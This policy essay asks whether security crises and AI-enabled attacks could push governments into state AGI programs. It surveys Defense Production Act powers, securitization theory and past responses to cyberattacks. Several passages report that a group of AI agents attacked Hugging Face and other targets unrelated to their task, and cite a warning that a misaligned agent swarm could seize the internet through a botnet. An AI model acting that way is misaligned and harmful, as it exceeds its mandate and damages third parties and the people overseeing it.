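# Security crises and AI-enabled attacks as potential triggers for state AGI programs

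## What a state AGI program is and how a crisis could lead to one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in every cognitive area. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, focus mostly on superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass people. Private companies do most of the work toward AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AGI, and they develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Frontier AI" can also refer to the few companies that build these models.

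A state AGI program is a government effort to own, direct or pool frontier development, with advanced AI as its stated goal. The most common comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. The United States has not gone that far. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) concluded in July that the country was not close to formal nationalization (the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership), though it found many steps short of that.

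A crisis is a possible trigger for a state AGI program, meaning an event that makes a government adopt a measure it would not otherwise have adopted at that time. Officials keep unfinished plans on hand, and a crisis that speeds up the signing of one by two months has much less effect than a crisis that revives an abandoned idea. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the crisis, so every claim about a trigger rests partly on guesswork.

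### From customer to owner

States can involve themselves in AI development in at least seven ways, and it helps to put them in rough order of strength.

Procurement is the weakest form of government control. The government buys access to a model and gains the influence of a large customer, which the company can avoid by declining the sale. Security requirements affect how the company operates, through measures such as clearances for researchers, guards for data centers, and rules for protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). The company still chooses what to build. Requiring approval before release limits that choice, because officials can veto the product. Washington has so far not adopted a formal veto. An executive order of June 2026 rejects licensing and offers labs a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to a model before release,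 though The Cairo Review cites reports that several executives now believe they are expected to provide early access.

Equity stakes come next, though their place in the order depends on the voting rights they carry. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. Kalash wants such stakes to carry capped votes or none, and a 5 percent stake without votes gives officials far less say than a release veto does.

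Under compelled priority, the state orders a company to serve it ahead of other customers. In pooled development, the government directs one project that combines several companies' researchers and chips, and the companies may survive as contractors. The last form of control is state ownership. In soft nationalization, the state moves along this range without taking ownership, gaining control through contracts, rules, equity stakes and security requirements.

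### Speed and control

Discussions of nationalization tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the government's response sped up frontier development (acceleration) or slowed, stopped or placed conditions on development or release (restriction). The second is who controls what a developer builds, what it releases and whom it serves. The answers vary independently, and there are examples of all four combinations.

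The Manhattan Project combined acceleration with state control. The IndiaAI Mission accelerates development by giving domestic developers public money and computing power, but leaves companies in charge of their own work. Kalash does mention reports that New Delhi may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. The other two combinations both occurred at Anthropic in 2026. The company restricted its Mythos model on its own authority, giving it only to selected organizations because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. The government then imposed a restriction itself, directing a temporary limit on access to Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model.

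Some measures don't fit the scheme. A program that collected most of the country's advanced chips would speed up its own work and stall everyone outside it, so the analysis sometimes has to specify whose work a measure speeds up.

### What a president can already order

In a crisis, an American president would look first to existing legal powers. The one most often discussed in connection with AI is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for steering industry toward national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes three surviving parts of the law.

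Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Officials could order a lab to run a military job before its commercial ones, or order a cloud company to hand over computing time. It is much less clear whether they could make a lab build something it does not want to build. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down an order for an item it does not supply. A lab could argue that a model stripped of its safeguards is such an item, and the government could answer that it is the same product with a setting changed. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the act against Anthropic raised this question but did not settle it.

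Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and this power matters more for a state program. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. No company would change hands, but the result would come close to a ban on private competition. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, above all without approval from Congress or the courts. There are conditions, too. To control the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. (The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on Title I as a whole. The statute attaches them to controls on general distribution,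 which leaves priority contracts easier to use.)

A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If Congress passes it, a crisis would become a legal requirement for compelling a company under Title I, as well as a political reason to do so.

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for production that national defense needs. It could pay for power plants, chip factories or data centers. Companies can decline this support. The fund behind it can carry over only $750 million a year in unobligated money, and purchases or subsidies above $50 million for one shortfall need an act of Congress. Congress can provide more, as it did with $10 billion during the pandemic, and the Pentagon requested about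 $30.4 billion in total funding under the act for the 2027 fiscal year.

Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers. One of these lets the government gather information from industry, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations and notes that companies had to share results but did not have to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Title VII also allows "voluntary agreements", under which rival companies can plan together with the government. Trump used these for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*. AI labs that chose to take part could pool safety findings or even research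 in the same way.

The act no longer includes a power to take property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Title II granted that power in 1950 and Congress let it expire in 1953. A president who wanted to seize a lab would need another source of authority, and the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills makes that hard without Congress.

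Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act are in force only through temporary extensions. Most of the act lapsed for some weeks in October and November 2025. Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026, and in December extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on September 2 according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), extended it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of that part of the law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new end date at December 11. On October 22, Trump used the act's financial incentives for oil production, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported, which he could not have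 done if Title III had lapsed. Four provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the voluntary agreements and the separate system for reviewing foreign investments, but not the power to make companies put government orders first, so the government would lack that power if an AI crisis came during a lapse.

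Three other tools work by exclusion, and this limits their use for anyone trying to build a program.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national security systems, on the ground that an adversary could use the supplier's products to sabotage or spy on those systems. The Pentagon can also require other contractors to leave the products out of that work. The designation does not let it order the company to build, change or release anything, and it does not bind customers who have no defense business. The threat of designation puts real pressure on a lab with many government clients, but carrying it out cuts officials off from the model they wanted.

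Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before chips, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, so the controls can apply to a lab's own staff as well as its customers. They do not let the government make a lab develop anything, and they do not formally restrict sales to Americans. In practice, though, a company that offers its model worldwide over the internet might have to withhold it from everyone while it worked out who its users were.

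The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign government or person has an interest. The president could use it to force a foreign investor out of a lab's funding round or immediately cut off a foreign customer, but not to run an American-owned lab or direct its research. The threat must also come wholly or in large part from outside the country. An attack by a foreign intelligence service would meet that requirement, but an accident with a model built and run in California probably would not.

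None of these laws creates a state AGI program. Title I comes closest because a president could use it to control computing power, but that would extend a law Congress wrote for steel and aluminum to an industry where no court has tested it.

### Three predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast of a government project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects the stakes to be the main cause. As models approach and then pass human ability, he argues, the national security establishment will see that it cannot leave superintelligence to startups, and some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He compares this shift to the early weeks of Covid in 2020, when Washington went from indifference to spending trillions. He doesn't think the project needs formal nationalization. He imagines something like the Pentagon's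 relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state, with the core researchers moving into a secure facility. The project's purpose is speed, because he wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, answered him the same year. The group thinks a single consolidated project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. More than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of people are involved, and policymakers would fear losing the American lead by disrupting the companies that hold it. It instead expects soft nationalization, in which the government adds controls as security worries grow, from inspections and clearances to board seats and control over chips, and takes full ownership only as a last resort. It also expects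 Washington to refuse to slow development unless China is part of the deal. In one of the group's three scenarios, evidence of a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons leads to board seats, clearances and compulsory military work. The government takes full ownership in only one scenario, where a small biotech company's model makes it easy to design viruses and the government buys the company and bans similar private research.

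The Cairo Review reaches a similar view from the events of 2026. It expects the government to seek visibility into the labs first, then set conditions on release, then integrate the labs with defense work, and nationalize them outright only if those steps fail or a crisis strikes. The triggers it names are a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence is hardly a crisis, since it builds up gradually through contracts, but it may do more than any single event to bring the labs under state control.

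The remaining prediction, which many people in AI policy share, is that a serious incident will bring regulation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. They expect inspectors, mandatory tests and licenses, and a slower, more expensive industry that stays in private hands. The Fable 5 dispute lends this some support, since The Cairo Review expects it to strengthen the case for formal review and mandatory reporting. However, the analogy is weakened by the fact that nuclear power already had a licensing agency in 1979, while frontier AI in the United States has none. After an AI accident, officials would first have to create a regulator.

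Aschenbrenner's forecast is the easiest to check because it has a date and a describable result. Soft nationalization is harder to pin down. Most industries are heavily regulated without being called nationalized, and if every new reporting rule counts as a step toward nationalization, the prediction is almost certain to come true. It also overlaps with the Three Mile Island view, since a license for releasing models would fit both. The fairest way to separate them is by the purpose of the license. A license that only holds every developer to the same safety conditions is regulation, but if officials use their approval to steer one company's customers, research or military work, state control has grown, whatever the legal form.

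Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to frontier development, rate a US national project as high risk for war, for loss of control over AI and for a bad political order that nobody can undo. They list an arms race and the breaking of international norms among its drawbacks, which would give rivals good reason for alarm. But they also think such a project would make it possible to impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading, and their research agenda includes the question of how a government might move from the project to something safer. A government that directs the only frontier project can order it to stop, whereas stopping five companies would take persuasion or legislation. Hastings-Woodhouse would prepare for a decision to stop by giving a board legal power to refuse new training runs and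 having a team work on ways to verify an international agreement. A board can't secure the other side's consent, though, and a rival that has spent several years racing to catch up with an American crash program may not be willing to stop when Washington is.

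## How AI comes to be framed as a national security threat

After an AI crisis, officials have to decide what the danger is before they can decide how to respond. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. One adviser could see in this attack a technology nobody controls, while another could see a weapon that the United States should master before China does. Both would call it a national security matter, but they would recommend opposite policies to the president.

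Securitization theory tries to explain how one description of a danger comes to prevail. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to survival and the people who matter accept that. Danger alone is not enough, and many things that kill people are never treated as security issues.

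### Who makes the claim and who has to believe it

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde look for four things in any such case. The first is a speaker, usually someone with authority, such as a leader, an official or a lobby. The second is something whose survival the speaker says is at stake, which can be the state, an economy, a culture or humanity. The third is an audience that has to accept the claim. The fourth is exceptional measures that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal legal rights. Seizing a lab by presidential order would be an exceptional measure, but a safety law that Congress passes after a year of hearings would not, however strict it is.

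The typical argument for treating an issue as a security threat is that unless we deal with it now, nothing else will matter, because we won't be here, or won't be free, to deal with the rest. Making that argument is only a securitizing move. Securitization succeeds when the audience accepts the argument and gives it enough support that the government could legitimately use exceptional measures, even if it never does. A security claim about AI can therefore convince its audience without triggering a state AGI program, because a trigger requires the government to use those measures.

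The three authors also do not think securitization is generally good, because emergencies cut debate short. They usually prefer that an issue return to ordinary bargaining, a shift they call desecuritization.

Didier Bigo and the Paris School of security studies criticize the theory's reliance on speeches. They argue that police forces, intelligence services and databases turn issues into security matters through daily routine, without anyone declaring an emergency. Defenders reply that the 1998 book already allows for this: once people have accepted a threat for long enough, institutions handle it as a matter of course, and nobody has to argue each year that a country needs an army. That reply fits armies better than AI, because contracts and clearances can draw a lab toward the state before anyone has won the public argument that AI is a security threat.

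Another objection, which Thierry Balzacq raised in 2005, is that a claim's success depends heavily on circumstances, such as what the audience already fears and how much power the speaker has. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list conditions that help a claim succeed, including the speaker's position and the history of the alleged threat, but Balzacq wants these at the center of the analysis. He seems right about AI, since a warning about rogue agents was much less persuasive before any agents had gone rogue.

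The audience is the vaguest part of the theory, because it is unclear who has to accept the claim and how anyone would know that they had. Paul Roe helped clarify this in a 2008 study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq by separating the moral support a public can give from the formal support only a body like Parliament can give. Tony Blair got formal support while much of the public remained unconvinced.

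Researchers have begun to apply securitization theory to AI. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms tend to occur within 15 words of each other in official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. All three governments write about AI safety, but the central terms in the EU texts are "high risk" and the procedures for certifying a product. In the American texts, "safety" tends to appear near "robustness" and "reliability", and in the Chinese texts its closest neighbor is "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that securitization explains how AI got onto the security agenda but explains little of what governments do with it afterwards, which depends on their institutions' existing habits. However, word distances are weak evidence about practice, and the American texts include President Biden's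 2023 order, which has been revoked.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices that had several reasonable answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival, and meaningful regulation becomes very hard to defend. Its evidence includes the submissions that AI companies, including Anthropic and Amazon, sent to the White House in 2025. Securitization theory was developed mostly to explain how governments claim extra powers, but here the survival argument serves to keep the government out.

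### Autumn 2026: the technology as the threat

The clearest recent example is the argument that followed the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

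He conceded that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This adds a timeline to the "deal with this now" argument, although the timeline is his own guess.

His proposals are milder than the threat would suggest. Companies would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing does not mean halting. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, picks out the most exceptional proposal,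 a waiver of antitrust law. Without one, competitors who agree to slow down would normally risk prosecution as a cartel.

On September 23 Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI was "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). He again made modest requests, including a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards and, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds, international reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that the moment "calls for extreme care" and that elected governments, not labs in San Francisco alone, should make the most important decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned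 of an "unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

However, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, said that "fear-based narratives" were the wrong way to decide the future of the technology, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He saw the biggest risk as only a few companies and countries having powerful AI, and he wanted better disclosure of incidents and more open models. In the theory's terms, he was trying to desecuritize the issue. He also had a commercial interest in doing so, since open models are his business.

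### Autumn 2026: China as the threat

President Trump responded within 72 hours of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express, calling the fear of AI a "hoax". On September 21 he posted that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reports that he compared warnings that AI will kill people to environmentalists' complaints about climate change. The next day he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

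In these statements, the American lead is what needs protecting. The audience is partly voters and partly foreign governments that might want a treaty. Trump asked mostly for inaction, with the Justice Department ready to "rein things in" if companies went too far, though he did not explain under what law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to the argument that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described, repeating it almost word for word when he said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

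The text of Executive Order 14434 of September 29 gives limited support to the common view that the order is part of this race. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". It praises American innovation but doesn't mention China, any threat or any emergency. The president's science adviser had until November 28 to propose a legal definition. The old definition applies until someone changes it, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That would include a film recommender, so "Super Intelligence" in a federal document no longer means what researchers mean by superintelligence.

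The publicity around the order presents AI as a race. According to 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian-language report, the White House fact sheet credits Trump with ensuring that the United States leads and wins in the field, and cites more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up science. The order itself reads more like marketing. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that Trump told the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", and Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's public image. By the standards of the 1998 book, the renaming is closer to desecuritization than to a security claim, because it replaces a word that many people had come to fear with one that is supposed to sound promising.

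### Who accepted what

Industry accepted much of Amodei's case. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, though they also had something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares, and asks why the industry should police itself. This objection to the speaker does not make the botnet any less likely, but it gave people who already distrusted the labs a reason not to listen.

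Governments at the Security Council disagreed about how to regulate AI. Britain and France backed international rules, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted each country to build its own expertise.

The American public seems to have sided with the labs' warnings, up to a point. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64 percent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 called it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 73 percent of respondents to an ABC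 News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. People who worry about hacking and jobs do not necessarily believe there is an emergency. It is also impossible to tell from these polls how much Amodei's essay influenced opinion, since people were angry about electricity bills too.

Roe's distinction fits well here. Those who wanted to slow down had moral support from much of the public, but formal power over federal policy lay with a president who had rejected the claim of an emergency before the Security Council met. He did give some ground, as Washington agreed on a hotline with China for AI incidents and signed a voluntary accord on audits with the companies. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that by November 19, in Shenzhen, he was saying that "we have to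 be careful" with the technology's "bad elements", while still opposing anything that would "control and stifle" it. He had accepted that a problem existed, but not that it justified exceptional measures.

Amodei holds positions from both sides. In his September essay, he also calls for chip controls against China. Falcucci complains in a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that phrases like "grave danger" and "militarily existential" leave Beijing little reason to negotiate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is more asserted than shown, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to deliver that kind of dominance. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves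 itself, but describes a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. I find it hard to see how a halt could win in Washington when its most prominent sympathizer makes its opponents' main argument.

### What this predicts about a crisis

The threat officials settle on before a crisis, or in its first weeks, may shape whether they respond by racing to develop AGI or by halting its development, a claim worth testing.

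A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarized in The New Indian Express, suggests how this could work. It models two rivals whose choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and their doubts about whether the prize exists. Trump's and Bessent's language implies the largest possible advantage for the winner, which, according to the column, does more than any other factor to shrink the room for a rational agreement. Amodei's swarm increases the expected harm from losing control. A crisis would push officials to revise one of these estimates, and the story they already believe probably affects which one.

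Fear of China is a much stronger argument for developing AI quickly than for putting it under government control. Aschenbrenner uses it to argue for a government project, while the companies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* use it to argue for fewer rules.

Several findings would count against this claim. One would be a government ordering a halt while still talking about winning the race. The temporary limit on Anthropic's Fable 5 is a small example, since this administration restricted an American model while promising American dominance. Framing would add nothing if the type of event alone determined the response, so that domestic accidents brought restrictions and foreign attacks brought money no matter what leaders had said beforehand. Memos showing that officials already had a finished plan and found the justification later would also weaken the claim.

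Any test of this claim has to identify the winning story from speeches, votes or polls that predate the measure, because the claim can't fail if the measure itself is the evidence for which story won. The claim passes for autumn 2026, when the president believed in the race both before and after the Hugging Face attack and Washington ordered no general halt. But that was an easy test, because the attack did so little damage that it might not have prompted any government to act. An incident that cost billions, under a president who still talked mainly about beating China, would be a much harder test.

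## What governments did after major cyberattacks

Governments' responses to major cyberattacks since 2007 are the best available guide to how they would react if AI made such an attack much worse. These responses have been fairly consistent. Governments made companies report more, set security standards and punished foreign attackers, but they did not take companies over. Australia came closest, with a law that lets an intelligence agency work inside a company's computer systems.

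### Estonia, WannaCry and NotPetya

On April 27, 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, attackers began flooding the websites of parliament, ministries, newspapers and banks with junk traffic. The attacks came in waves for about three weeks and interrupted online banking. The largest bank reportedly lost about $1 million. Estonia's foreign minister blamed the Kremlin within days, but by September the defense minister conceded that he had no proof the Russian state had ordered the attacks. Moscow refused to help investigators, and an Estonian court convicted only one person, a local student whom it fined about $1,600.

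In 2008, a year after the cyberattacks on Estonia, the country adopted a national cybersecurity strategy, NATO approved its first cyber defense policy, and several allies set up a cyber defense center in Tallinn. Estonia had proposed the center in 2004, and NATO commanders had approved the concept in 2006, so the attacks, which often get the credit for the center, probably sped up an existing plan.

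Ten years later, two attacks did far more damage. On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. On June 27, Russian military hackers used an update to Ukrainian tax software to spread NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The White House later estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion.

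The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after that attack. The victims had rebuilt their systems well before then. The United States imposed sanctions over NotPetya in March 2018, and that September it charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and sanctioned him and his employer. It did not indict the Russian officers behind NotPetya until October 2020.

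Neither attack led Washington to regulate the companies that had been hit. WannaCry embarrassed the US government because the worm spread through a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for its own use until hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding when agencies should tell software makers about such flaws. Britain introduced binding security rules for essential services in May 2018, but these implemented a European directive from 2016.

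### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the spies had used them to get into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. Orion kept working, so the damage was lost secrets and the cost of removing the intruders.

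The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and advises private companies, immediately ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, but it had no power to order companies to do the same. US agencies called the hackers "likely Russian" within about three weeks. On April 15, 2021, four months after the discovery, the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff, and sanctioned six Russian technology companies.

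President Biden signed the main domestic response, Executive Order 14028, on May 12, 2021. It required agencies to adopt encryption and multi-factor login within 180 days, and directed federal standards officials to write security guidelines for software that the government buys. It also removed contract terms that had kept suppliers from sharing information about breaches, and created a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents, much as investigators study air crashes. Companies that did not sell to the government could ignore most of the order.

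Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on federal cybersecurity in May 2021, five days after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. However, the White House had said in February that it was preparing executive action in response to the SolarWinds hack, so the pipeline attack more likely affected the order's timing and publicity than its contents.

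The ransomware hit Colonial's business network on May 7. The company shut the pipeline down itself and restarted it on May 12, after panic buying had emptied gas stations across the Southeast. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department recovered roughly half of it in June. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by the retired Special Forces officer George Franco, suggests that the lack of preparation for a manual shutdown and restart may have been a key failure.

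The FBI attributed the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack to the DarkSide criminal group unusually quickly, on May 10. The government's first emergency measures loosened rules, for instance by letting fuel truck drivers work longer hours. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. On May 27, it announced a directive requiring operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and check their defenses within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware. A year later, after operators complained that the rules were too rigid, the TSA let them choose how to reach the required results.

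The TSA's pipeline directives are a much better example of a trigger than Executive Order 14028, because the TSA had held the legal power to issue them for years but used it on pipeline cybersecurity only after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

### A reporting law without a rule

Congress wanted a similar reporting duty for the whole economy, but an attempt to include one in the annual defense bill failed in December 2021. Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act the following March, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the law to concerns raised by SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and adds that fears of cyberattacks linked to the invasion made it more urgent. The invasion may well have decided the timing, since the two attacks had not been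 enough to pass a reporting duty three months earlier.

The law requires companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It generally bars regulators from using those reports to punish the companies that send them. The reporting duties start only once CISA issues a final rule, and Congress gave the agency until March 2024 to propose one and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024. It estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry complained about the proposal's breadth and cost.

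In August 2025 CISA delayed the final rule until May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It missed that date and a later target of September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still open on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, more than five and a half years after the Colonial attack.

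### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, press reports revealed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The White House eventually counted nine companies breached. The hackers collected call records in bulk, listened to some politicians' calls and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. US agencies blamed China within weeks of the first reports, although the FBI later said the campaign had begun by 2019 at the latest.

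The US government's response was weak for an intrusion of this size. In December 2024 Congress approved about $3 billion to finish replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks, a program that predated the attack. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company for its part in the hacking. The same week, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. Days later the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating the attack. In November 2025 the FCC, under new leadership, withdrew its ruling and said it preferred to rely on carriers' voluntary cooperation.

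The only new binding duty on the carriers lasted ten months. A crisis can trigger a measure that lacks the support to survive a change of government, especially when the measure relies on a strained interpretation of an old law.

### Australia's power to step in

Australia went further, and no single attack explains why. Its government was already consulting on new powers over critical infrastructure in August 2020, months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered. Michael Pezzullo, who ran the Department of Home Affairs, told a parliamentary committee that the country's signals intelligence agency could not lawfully use its capabilities on infrastructure networks, and that he wanted the power to change that "tonight", InnovationAus reported. Technology companies called the takeover powers "unworkable", according to iTnews' *Cyber incident takeover powers reintroduced to parliament*. The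 committee still advised Parliament to split the bill and pass these powers first, judging the threat "too great to stall introduction of these essential measures", according to iTnews' *Govt cyber incident intervention powers likely to be rushed in*. The powers became law in December 2021 as an amendment to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018.

The process starts with voluntary help, according to a Department of Home Affairs chart. If that does not resolve the incident, the department's secretary asks the minister for home affairs to authorize a particular step. The minister must be satisfied that the incident affects critical infrastructure and poses a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defense or security, and that no other regulatory system could deal with it.

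The mildest step is to order a company to hand over information about the incident. The secretary can also order the company to take a specific action, such as disconnecting a server, but only after the minister has consulted the company and found it unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. This order must also be proportionate and technically feasible.

If such an order would not work either, the government can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence and cyber agency, to act directly on the company's systems. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's official guide, *Government Assistance*, calls this a measure of "absolute last resort" and limits it to computer-related activities. The inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies reviews what the directorate does. An authorization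 lasts at most 20 days, after which the secretary must apply again. The government must also report each use to a parliamentary committee, though companies can't challenge the decision under the main judicial review statute, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers.

The government does not appear to have used the intervention power. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (December 2025) called the last-resort powers "untested", but Global Shield is an advocacy group and was asking for more exercises. The annual reports to Parliament, which must include statistics on the powers, would be better evidence.

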